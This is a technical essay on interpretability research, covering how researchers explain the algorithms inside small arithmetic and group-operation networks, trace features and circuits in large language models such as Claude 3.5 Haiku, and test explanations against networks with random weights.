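The two algorithms give different scores. With w for the angle between neighbouring numbers, they are:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

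The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair. The Pizza gives it 0.90 for 4 + 5 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, because the midpoint of 3 and 6 is close to the centre. Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 75%. If they had tested only the Clock formula, 75% might have looked like decent support for the wrong algorithm.

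Another test measured how a small change to either number's vector affects the network's output scores. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two vectors, so changing one has the same effect as changing the other. The Clock generally lacks this symmetry. On a scale where 1 means identical effects, the result was 0.99 for the network with fixed attention and 0.33 for the standard transformer.

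The Pizza does badly on pairs from opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoints fall near the centre, where all the lines meet. The network got 32.8% of the sums right with only one circle and 91.4% with three, since numbers that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

The standard transformer did use the Clock, so the account of the original network still held, but these results showed that similar networks trained on the same task can work differently. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the settings could switch a network from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas at once, and others used more complicated procedures that didn't involve circles.

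### Groups, subgroups and cosets

Other researchers looked for an account that would cover many tasks like modular addition. In mathematics, a group is a collection of things with a rule for combining any two of them into a member of the collection. One member, the identity, leaves whatever it is combined with unchanged. Every member has an inverse that undoes it, and (x combined with y) combined with z is always the same as x combined with (y combined with z). The numbers 0 to 5 form a group under addition modulo 6. So do the six shuffles of three cards, where we combine two shuffles by doing one after the other.

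A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. Modulo 6, {0, 3} is a subgroup, because adding 0s and 3s can only give 0 or 3. Adding 1 to both members gives {1, 4}, and adding 2 gives {2, 5}. These three sets are the cosets of the subgroup, and together they contain every number from 0 to 5 exactly once.

With cards, the order of the shuffles matters, so there are two kinds of coset. Two of the six shuffles leave the first card in place, and they form a subgroup. Its left cosets group the shuffles by where they put the first card, while its right cosets group them by which card they bring to the first position.

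### The account based on matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) mainly studied networks that combine two shuffles of five cards. There are 120 such shuffles, so each network has to combine 14,400 ordered pairs.

Their account comes from representation theory. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. For addition modulo 7, the matrices can be rotations, and multiplying the rotations for 5 and 4 gives the rotation for 2. An irreducible representation is one that doesn't break down into smaller ones.

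Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up a matrix for each input and multiplies the two. To score a candidate answer, it multiplies the result by the matrix of the candidate's inverse and adds up the numbers on the diagonal (the trace). The trace is largest when the candidate is right. Adding angles is a special case of this procedure in which the matrices are rotations. The trace of a rotation by θ is 2 cos θ, so for 5 + 4 modulo 7 the procedure gives exactly double the scores in the "Frequency 1" column above.

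The evidence looked strong:

- In the main network, two irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The "sign" representation records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. The "standard" one uses 4 × 4 matrices that track where the cards go.
- Almost everything in the input vectors lay in 17 directions, as many as the two representations have matrix entries, although 120 were possible.
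- The matrix for the combined shuffle could be read from the neurons' activity almost perfectly.
- Removing the standard matrix for the combined shuffle raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55. Replacing the relevant neurons with the matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%.

Chughtai and colleagues got similar results for seven groups and two network designs. The representations a network learned varied with its random starting weights, but the researchers concluded that all of the networks used this algorithm.

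### The account based on cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same design on the same task but found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number.

Suppose we want to know whether two shuffles together move the first card to the second position. The first shuffle moves that card to some position p, and the second shuffle moves the card in some position q to the second position. The two shuffles together therefore do what we want exactly when p = q. The coset that the first shuffle belongs to determines p, and the coset that the second belongs to determines q. A neuron can check whether p and q are equal by giving each position a different number, such as 1, −1 and 0, and subtracting the number for p from the number for q. The result is zero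 only if p = q.

A ReLU also turns negative results into zero, so another neuron with the signs reversed has to cover those cases. If either neuron is active, the card hasn't gone to that position. With five cards, the 25 combinations of card and position are enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles.

Stander and colleagues measured how much a neuron's inputs varied within the cosets of a subgroup. Across 128 networks trained on five cards and 100 trained on six, over 99% of neurons fitted the cosets of some subgroup, most of them almost perfectly. In 126 of the 128 five-card networks, removing the neurons that didn't fit did not change accuracy.

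They also tested predictions by intervention. If the two inputs to a neuron have to cancel, reversing the signs of both should not hurt accuracy, but reversing only one should ruin it. Accuracy was 100% with both reversed and 0% with only one reversed. And if the ReLU's treatment of negative numbers only interferes with the computation, replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should improve the network. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, which didn't follow from the matrix account.

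Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. For the standard representation, the trace equals the number of cards that the candidate and the right answer put in the same place, minus one, so a network that only counted matching cards would produce scores that look like traces. Weighted sums can also convert a record of where each card goes into the standard matrix, and back again. Researchers could therefore recover the matrix from a network that had never multiplied matrices, and removing the matrix would also remove the record.

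### A third account that includes both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, argue that both teams had found real properties of single neurons but hadn't explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account left the ReLU step unexplained. The coset account didn't specify which numbers the neurons should assign to the positions or what the output weights should be, and it didn't fully explain why each neuron used only one irreducible representation.

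With three cards, we can picture the positions as the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each shuffle rotates or flips the triangle onto itself, and these rotations and flips are the standard representation. The corners form a ρ-set, which is a set of vectors that a representation (ρ) only rearranges. Wu and colleagues, who use this term, found the corners of a tetrahedron in a network's weights for four cards.

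The numbers 1, −1 and 0 are now the heights of the tilted triangle's three corners. Every neuron in the circuit has to use the same heights. The circuit has nine neurons, one for each combination of card and position. The triangle also determines the output weights. An active neuron subtracts its full activation from the score of every answer that puts its card in its position, and adds half its activation to the score of every other answer.

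Suppose both shuffles swap the first two cards, so that together they change nothing. Three neurons are active:

| Neuron | Activation |
|---|---|
| Card 1 to position 2 | 2 |
| Card 1 to position 3 | 1 |
| Card 3 to position 2 | 1 |

"Change nothing" does none of these three things, so it gets half of 2 + 1 + 1, which is 2. "Swap cards 1 and 2" puts card 1 in position 2, so it loses 2 and gains half of 1 + 1, for a score of −1. Of the other four shuffles, two score ½ and two score −1, so "change nothing", the right answer, has the highest score. Any other pair of shuffles gives the same six scores, and the right answer always gets the 2.

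This account also explains a puzzling result from the first study. Two representations of the five-card group use 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learned one much more often than the other. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the representation learned more often and ten for the other. Since a circuit needs a neuron for each pair of vectors, the first takes at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

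They claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained, though. They discovered this when they tried to turn their explanation into a proof of each network's accuracy and the attempt failed for many networks. In 45 of 100 networks, the neurons in a circuit didn't all use the same heights, or some of the required neurons were missing. All of the networks fitted both earlier studies' descriptions of single neurons, so those descriptions hadn't revealed the difference.

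Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset team's interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation couldn't hold, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions were therefore weaker evidence for the coset explanation than they had seemed.

### Revisions since 2025

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the whole numbers below 91 that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7 form one coset, those that leave remainder 10 when divided by 13 form another, and 10 is the only number in both.

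A prime modulus such as 7 has no useful cosets, but some sets come close. Modulo 6, a neuron that follows a wave of frequency 2 is active only on the coset {0, 3}. Modulo 7, the same kind of neuron is fully active on 0, less active on 3 and 4, and inactive on the rest. McCracken and colleagues call {3, 0, 4} an approximate coset. Each frequency only roughly indicates the answer, but only the right answer fits all the frequencies well. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this in Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention. They tested networks with up to four layers.

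*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise suggests that the two algorithms compute the same map, from a pair of angles to one angle, by different intermediate steps. The difference still matters for some predictions. We can predict how many frequencies a network will use from the shared description, but we need to know that it uses the Pizza algorithm to predict that it will have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

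*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 uses only a few frequencies and adds angles, as networks trained on addition do. Earlier studies of multiplication modulo a prime had found strong waves at every frequency, which suggested a less understandable algorithm than the one for addition. The paper attributes those waves to putting the numbers in the wrong order. The simpler pattern appears when the numbers are written as powers of a single number and ordered by exponent. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. To multiply 5 by 4, which are 3⁵ and 3⁴, we add the exponents to get 3⁹. Since the powers repeat every six steps, this equals 3³, or 6, which is also 20 modulo 7. Wolfram saw no clear mechanism in pictures of his trained automata, but this network's mechanism was also invisible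 until the numbers were reordered.

Theorists have begun to explain why networks learn these algorithms. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, in an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) constructs a solution mathematically and finds that its neurons essentially implement ρ-sets. For modular addition, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that frequencies compete within each neuron and the random starting weights determine which one wins. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that for groups in general, researchers still find out only after training which representations a network uses.

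### A rule, but which rule?

These networks are strong evidence against the claim that no trained network can have a semantic explanation. Their internal states represent angles or the positions of cards, and changing those states has the effects that the explanations predict. Saba could reply that networks with one hidden layer aren't deep, but the neurons of networks with several layers also fitted the approximate-coset account. He could also say that arithmetic is a special case because it follows exact rules. That is a fair reason not to generalise to language, but he would have to give up the claim that the arithmetic inside neural networks rules out explanation in principle.

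This history suggests that it is hard to tell when an explanation is correct. Chughtai and colleagues had evidence from the outputs, the weights, the neurons and interventions, but it didn't show that the network multiplied matrices. Stander and colleagues tested their own account more directly, and it also turned out to be incomplete. Most of the tests checked whether some information was present and whether the network needed it, and rival accounts often predicted the same results. The third account did better because it specified how all the weights in a circuit had to fit together.

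The later accounts kept much of the earlier ones, which gives some reason for optimism. The ρ-sets retain the representations and the cosets, and the approximate cosets retain the angles. But as Stander and colleagues stress, the researchers had a small network, well-understood mathematics and access to every possible input. Researchers studying large language models have none of these advantages.

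## What has been found inside large language models

Nobody has fully explained how a commercial chatbot works, but researchers have found many internal states in such models that they can describe in words, and they can change some of these states with predictable results.

The evidence for giving a model's internal state a label such as "Texas" may meet only Harding's information condition, or it may also meet the use condition. Showing that the label covers everything the internal state does requires much more evidence.

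### Millions of labelled directions

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find interpretable features in a one-layer transformer, but they didn't know whether the method would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model at the time. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Each autoencoder had fewer than 300 active features per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest one, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

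The strongest activations of one feature were nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. To check labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge", Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text fitted the label for about 1,000 of the feature's activations. The text fitted well wherever the feature was strongly active. Weaker activations occurred on text about similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text.

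This is good evidence that the feature carries information about the bridge, but it doesn't show that the label is complete. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring how often a feature stays inactive on text that fits its label. They also chose features with straightforward meanings for this test. They report that features can cause behaviour as well as respond to text, so the model uses at least some of them.

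A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Convincing feature labels are also weak evidence by themselves, because sparse autoencoders can find features that fit such labels even in networks with random weights.

### How to draw a graph for one prompt

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method for following a model's steps on a single prompt. In a companion paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The method has five steps:

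1. **Train a substitute for the MLP blocks.** The substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, learns to predict the output of the model's MLP blocks from a few active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token. Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks gives the "replacement model".
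2. **Correct it for one prompt.** The researchers run the prompt through the original model and copy its attention patterns. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original, they add an "error node" that makes up the difference.
3. **Calculate the contributions.** With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error nodes. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 on a later feature contributes 0.8. Together these contributions form the attribution graph.
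4. **Prune and label it.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. An algorithm removes the least influential parts, typically cutting the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
5. **Test it on the original model.** They change the features' directions in the original model's activations and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

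After the second step, the corrected replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. Evidence that the graph is right therefore has to come from the last step, not from this match.

### From Dallas to Sacramento

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "Austin". It might have combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

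The graph contained both steps. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas". Features for the word "capital" activated others that make the model more likely to name a capital, and these combined with "Texas" to produce "Austin". The graph also had direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model took a shortcut as well.

Lindsey and colleagues chose how to label and group the features before they tested those choices on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model continue with something that wasn't a capital.

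They then drew a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found features for "California" where the first graph had "Texas". When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the state to choose its answer. The result also comes close to meeting Harding's misrepresentation condition, because the model answered as if Dallas were in California.

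The label "Texas" doesn't cover everything these features do. One responds to text about law and government in Texas, which doesn't matter for this prompt but might for others. The swap also doesn't show whether the "California" features represent the state in general or mainly make "Sacramento" more likely. Researchers would need to test whether the same swap changes the answers to other questions, such as which ocean the state borders.

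The Dallas result is hard to reconcile with Saba's picture of networks as look-up tables, because a robot that copied the answer from the most similar example would have no intermediate step to change. Lindsey and colleagues also drew a graph for (4 + 5) * 3, which is similar to Saba's 3 * (5 + 2). The features for "4 + 5" made the answer 9 more likely, but they also activated later features that use the 9 as an intermediate result, and the model correctly answered 27. Lindsey and colleagues describe this graph as only suggestive of a general strategy.

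Another experiment tested whether the parts of a question have separate effects. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", which they had found with an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in all three languages. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot". They could also change only the language of the answer. Smolensky designed his vectors so that someone could replace one part of a sentence without disturbing the others, and here training had produced something similar. However, the synonym features had to be six times as active as normal, which is not a natural state for the model.

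### Rhymes chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model wrote the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line ending in "habit". Changes to these features affected the rhyme only when made at the line break.

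The "rabbit" features also influenced earlier words by activating features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. After a line about moonlight, the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

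The injected features seem to do more than make a word more likely wherever it fits. They worked only at the line break, and the rest of the line changed to lead up to the new word. So the model seems to use a state at the line break to determine how the line will end. Šekrst and Geld (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that researchers later changed the planned word with a different method, natural language autoencoders, and got the model to end the line on "mouse" about half the time.

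Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so these results don't show that the model always plans its rhymes. In the other poems, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned the rhymes.

### Checking a label on 10,000 sums

Researchers can rarely test a label on everything a feature might respond to, but they can come close with addition. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active.

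The model used two main paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the sum was near 92, the other worked out that it ended in 5, and only 95 fitted both. The second path depended on a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. When the researchers looked only at ordinary text, they thought this feature meant "the sum ends in 5". The full set of addition problems showed that it responds to the digits being added, and that separate features handle other pairs that give a 5, such as 7 and 8.

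Lindsey and colleagues found that the same feature was also active outside arithmetic exercises, in astronomical tables and scientific journal citations. In one citation, for volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, the model predicted 1995 as the year of publication, which is 1959 + 36. Replacing the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The model therefore uses the feature to add digits even when the text doesn't mention addition.

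Interventions on the digits gave less consistent results. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 + 59 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. If suppressing the 9 had likewise made the model add 6 to 6, the answer would have been 92, but it was 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

These were among the easiest labels to check, and the researchers still got some wrong. They expect dozens of features for different kinds of refusal to be much harder to tell apart, since nobody can list every possible request.

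### Does the graph explain only the substitute?

Šekrst and Geld object that an attribution graph primarily explains the replacement model. It explains the original model only if the two work in the same way, which matching outputs can't establish. They compare this to studying one animal as a stand-in for another, which biologists can do only if the two are alike in the relevant respects.

Replacement models differ from the originals. Without the corrections for a particular prompt, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

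Some differences between the graph and the original model are part of the design. When the researchers gave each layer of the 18-layer model its own transcoder, a prompt about Copenhagen produced a chain of seven steps in which "Copenhagen" features activated other "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model does repeat the step at each layer, the graph omits the repetition.

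Šekrst and Geld also give the best reply to their objection. The researchers changed the features in the original model and observed its output, so Claude 3.5 Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". If the replacement model had badly misrepresented the computation, its predictions would often have failed. This weakens the objection, although the features being changed still come from the transcoder.

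The reply works well for the broad claim that a state related to Texas helps determine the answer, but it is less convincing for more detailed claims about individual connections in a graph. When the researchers intervene, they hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects before that layer will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

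They also tested the connections more systematically by removing features from the original model and comparing the effects on other features with the strengths of influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. In another test, they made the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more trustworthy about nearby steps than about long chains.

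Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations that included Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since published replications and extensions of the method.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from those successes, and even these cases describe only a small part of what the model does. The researchers also judged the insight themselves, and they could have meant different things by "satisfying" on different prompts.

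The work is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that each graph takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, but a model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers a hard question.

Some of the failures happen because the method copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, so it misses the main step whenever that step happens in the attention blocks. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature for the correct option was active at that option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

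In another case, the researchers garbled the spelling of a request for password-stealing software, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This gap is worrying for safety work, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say that using their method to look for problems in a model and finding none would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

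The features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, so it would be wrong to label any one feature "the feature for saying 'during'".

### Reading the neurons directly

If single neurons had clear meanings, researchers could study the original model instead of a substitute. Goodfire, an interpretability company, claims that many neurons do. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes Goodfire's main example. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Goodfire used an attribution graph to pick out 18 neurons related to the film and removed them. The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, and the model answered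 "Simba". When Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

The comparison shows that these 18 neurons matter for the answer, but not that they carry information about *The Lion King*. An experiment by Yavuz on a much smaller model illustrates the difference. He found 12 neurons that help the model answer questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. He then replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, and the lead hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so they couldn't have carried information about which city to name, even though they helped the model answer.

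Yavuz tried similar riddles on three small models, though he didn't test Goodfire's neurons. He copied the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is, into the riddle. In 28 of 32 cases the model then preferred the simpler question's answer, while random neurons never had this effect. This is better evidence that the neurons carry relevant content. However, activations from an unrelated riddle also weakened the right answer, so part of the effect was disruption. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer, which makes it hard to single out one group as the circuit.

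### Networks with most of their weights removed

Another option is to train models that are easier to read from the start. In an ordinary transformer, a neuron may take inputs from thousands of others, and each may contribute a little. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of the weights to be zero during training, which left each neuron with few connections. They compared these sparse models with ordinary, "dense" models that predicted text about equally well.

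For a set of simple tasks, researchers removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its performance on the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in the dense ones. Each circuit was enough to do the task, and performance dropped sharply when only the circuit was removed. So the model uses these parts, and there are few enough of them for a person to read.

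*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, looked at single weights. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an understandable role, far more than in dense models, including Pythia-70m, which has 70 million weights.

These results counter one version of the complexity argument, that networks which process language must always be too tangled to follow. Wolfram expected understandable networks to be much less powerful, and they may be. The researchers' tests don't rule this out, because they covered only simple behaviours and not everything a leading chatbot does. A readable sparse model also doesn't explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues have begun to connect the two by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. An explanation that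 relies on a bridge is open to the same objection as one that relies on a transcoder, so researchers would again have to test it on the dense model.

### Concepts a model is ready to mention

Most of the labels so far came from the text that activates a feature. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) instead labels a state by the words it makes the model more likely to produce. It uses the Jacobian lens, named after the table of numbers that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the lens measures an activation's effect on the model's eventual output and averages it over many contexts. For instance, if a direction tends to make the word "France" more likely at some later point, the lens would label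 it "France", even if the model isn't about to write that word.

Gurnee and colleagues call the representations they find this way the J-space. Anthropic reports that changing them changes the model's performance on multi-step tasks, even though they are smaller in magnitude than other representations. It also reports that the model can use the same "France" representation to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The Dallas experiment lacked this kind of evidence. A state that only made "Paris" more likely would not help the model recall the currency, so the label "France" fits better than "about to name Paris".

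A label from the lens could still be wrong on a particular prompt, because it describes an average. It also describes what a state leads to, without identifying what in the prompt produced that state.

Outside researchers have started to examine this work. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) put questions to the Anthropic team in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* before the team published its report, and the team revised the report partly in response. They are known for the theory that inspired the study, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information widely available for reasoning and speech. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings do not settle whether Claude has experiences.

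When the Anthropic researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed fluently and grammatically and recalled simple facts, but it lost what they call its higher-order cognitive functions. Even a perfect reading of the J-space would therefore leave most of what the model does unexplained.

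## Explanations of random networks and rival explanations of trained ones

Researchers usually judge an explanation by how well it fits the network they are studying. This can mislead them, because the same method may give an equally convincing explanation of a network that has learned nothing, or several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. When they analysed the scans with methods common at the time, activity in some parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotional situations in the photographs.

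The mistake was statistical. A brain scan consists of thousands of small cubes called voxels. If researchers test 10,000 voxels and accept any pattern that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time, they should expect about 500 false discoveries. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a voxel would pass only if chance alone would produce its pattern less than once in 200,000 tests.

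In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), interpretability researchers argue that their field has a similar problem. They use "dead salmon" to mean a full analysis that returns an explanation even though the system is known to lack the relevant mechanism. To produce one, they gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, and tested whether its activations tracked the reviews' sentiment. Some of the main directions of variation in its layers correlated with sentiment at the 5% level. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect these correlations to survive that correction.

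They also trained a probe on each layer, and the probes predicted sentiment better than guessing. A stricter threshold doesn't solve this problem, because the activations do contain information that predicts sentiment. A network with random weights still gives each word its own vector, so "awful" has a similar effect on the activations whenever it occurs, and a probe can learn to associate that effect with bad reviews. The probe's result is correct about the activations, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that BERT had learned about sentiment.

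### Comparing a network with random copies of itself

A null model is a network known to lack the mechanism in question, such as one with random weights. Researchers can run their method on the trained network and on many null models, and then calculate

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the trained network) / (1 + number of null models)

If a probe on the trained network is right 74% of the time, and probes on 6 of 100 random copies do at least as well, the p-value is (6 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.07. That misses the usual 0.05 threshold, even though 74% is far better than guessing. With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough for a test at that threshold.

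*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests, each with 100 null models. The first used sentiment again, this time with 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies, although the gap widened in later layers. The accuracy of these probes is therefore no evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment, though it may have.

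In the second test, the probes had to identify parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The third test used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and the probes had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The null models kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the difference between trained and random was clear. The trained layers therefore added much less information about geography than we would infer from comparing the probes with guessing.

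The null model determines what the test measures. Fully random weights show what training as a whole contributed, while random layers on top of trained word vectors show what the layers contributed. Researchers can also use a partly trained network, or shuffle the labels a probe has to predict.

### Saliency maps that hardly depended on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already used this kind of comparison in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how much it matters to a network's answer. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for an answer would change if a given pixel changed slightly.

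Adebayo and colleagues took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working back to the first. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal when this happens. The maps from the gradient and from GradCAM did change. Those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same even when all the weights were random.

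Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. On a picture of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several groups of layers had been given random weights, although the map no longer agreed with the original about which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. The outline survives because it comes partly from the picture. For example, in a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their product with any gradient is zero, and the digit stands out whatever the network has learned.

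In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, so a viewer could have taken the map for a sensible explanation. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a trained network.

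*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), however, found that the outcome of the random-weight test depends on the images. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed the test. The choice of images may matter because a picture with a single object leaves little else to highlight, which makes the maps for trained and random networks look alike.

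Researchers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that its maps changed a lot when the network's weights were randomized, and treats this as a sign that they show what the model responds to. But passing the check doesn't establish this. A method that used the weights only to generate random spots would also pass, because new weights would give new spots.

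### Labels for the features of a random transformer

Researchers often score sparse autoencoders by how well their features fit short written labels. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these scores depend on what the model has learned.

They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version randomised every weight but kept the original mean and variance of each table of weights. Another kept the trained word vectors and randomised the rest. A third used the weights the models had before training. As a control, they ran the trained model with a new random vector each time a word occurred, so no word had a consistent meaning.

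A language model then wrote a label for each of 100 randomly chosen features per autoencoder. To score a label, the language model looked at text with some words marked and judged whether those words had activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of random and trained models about equally well by several measures.

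In the trained model, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words than those in earlier layers. In the random versions, most features responded to one word or a few at every layer.

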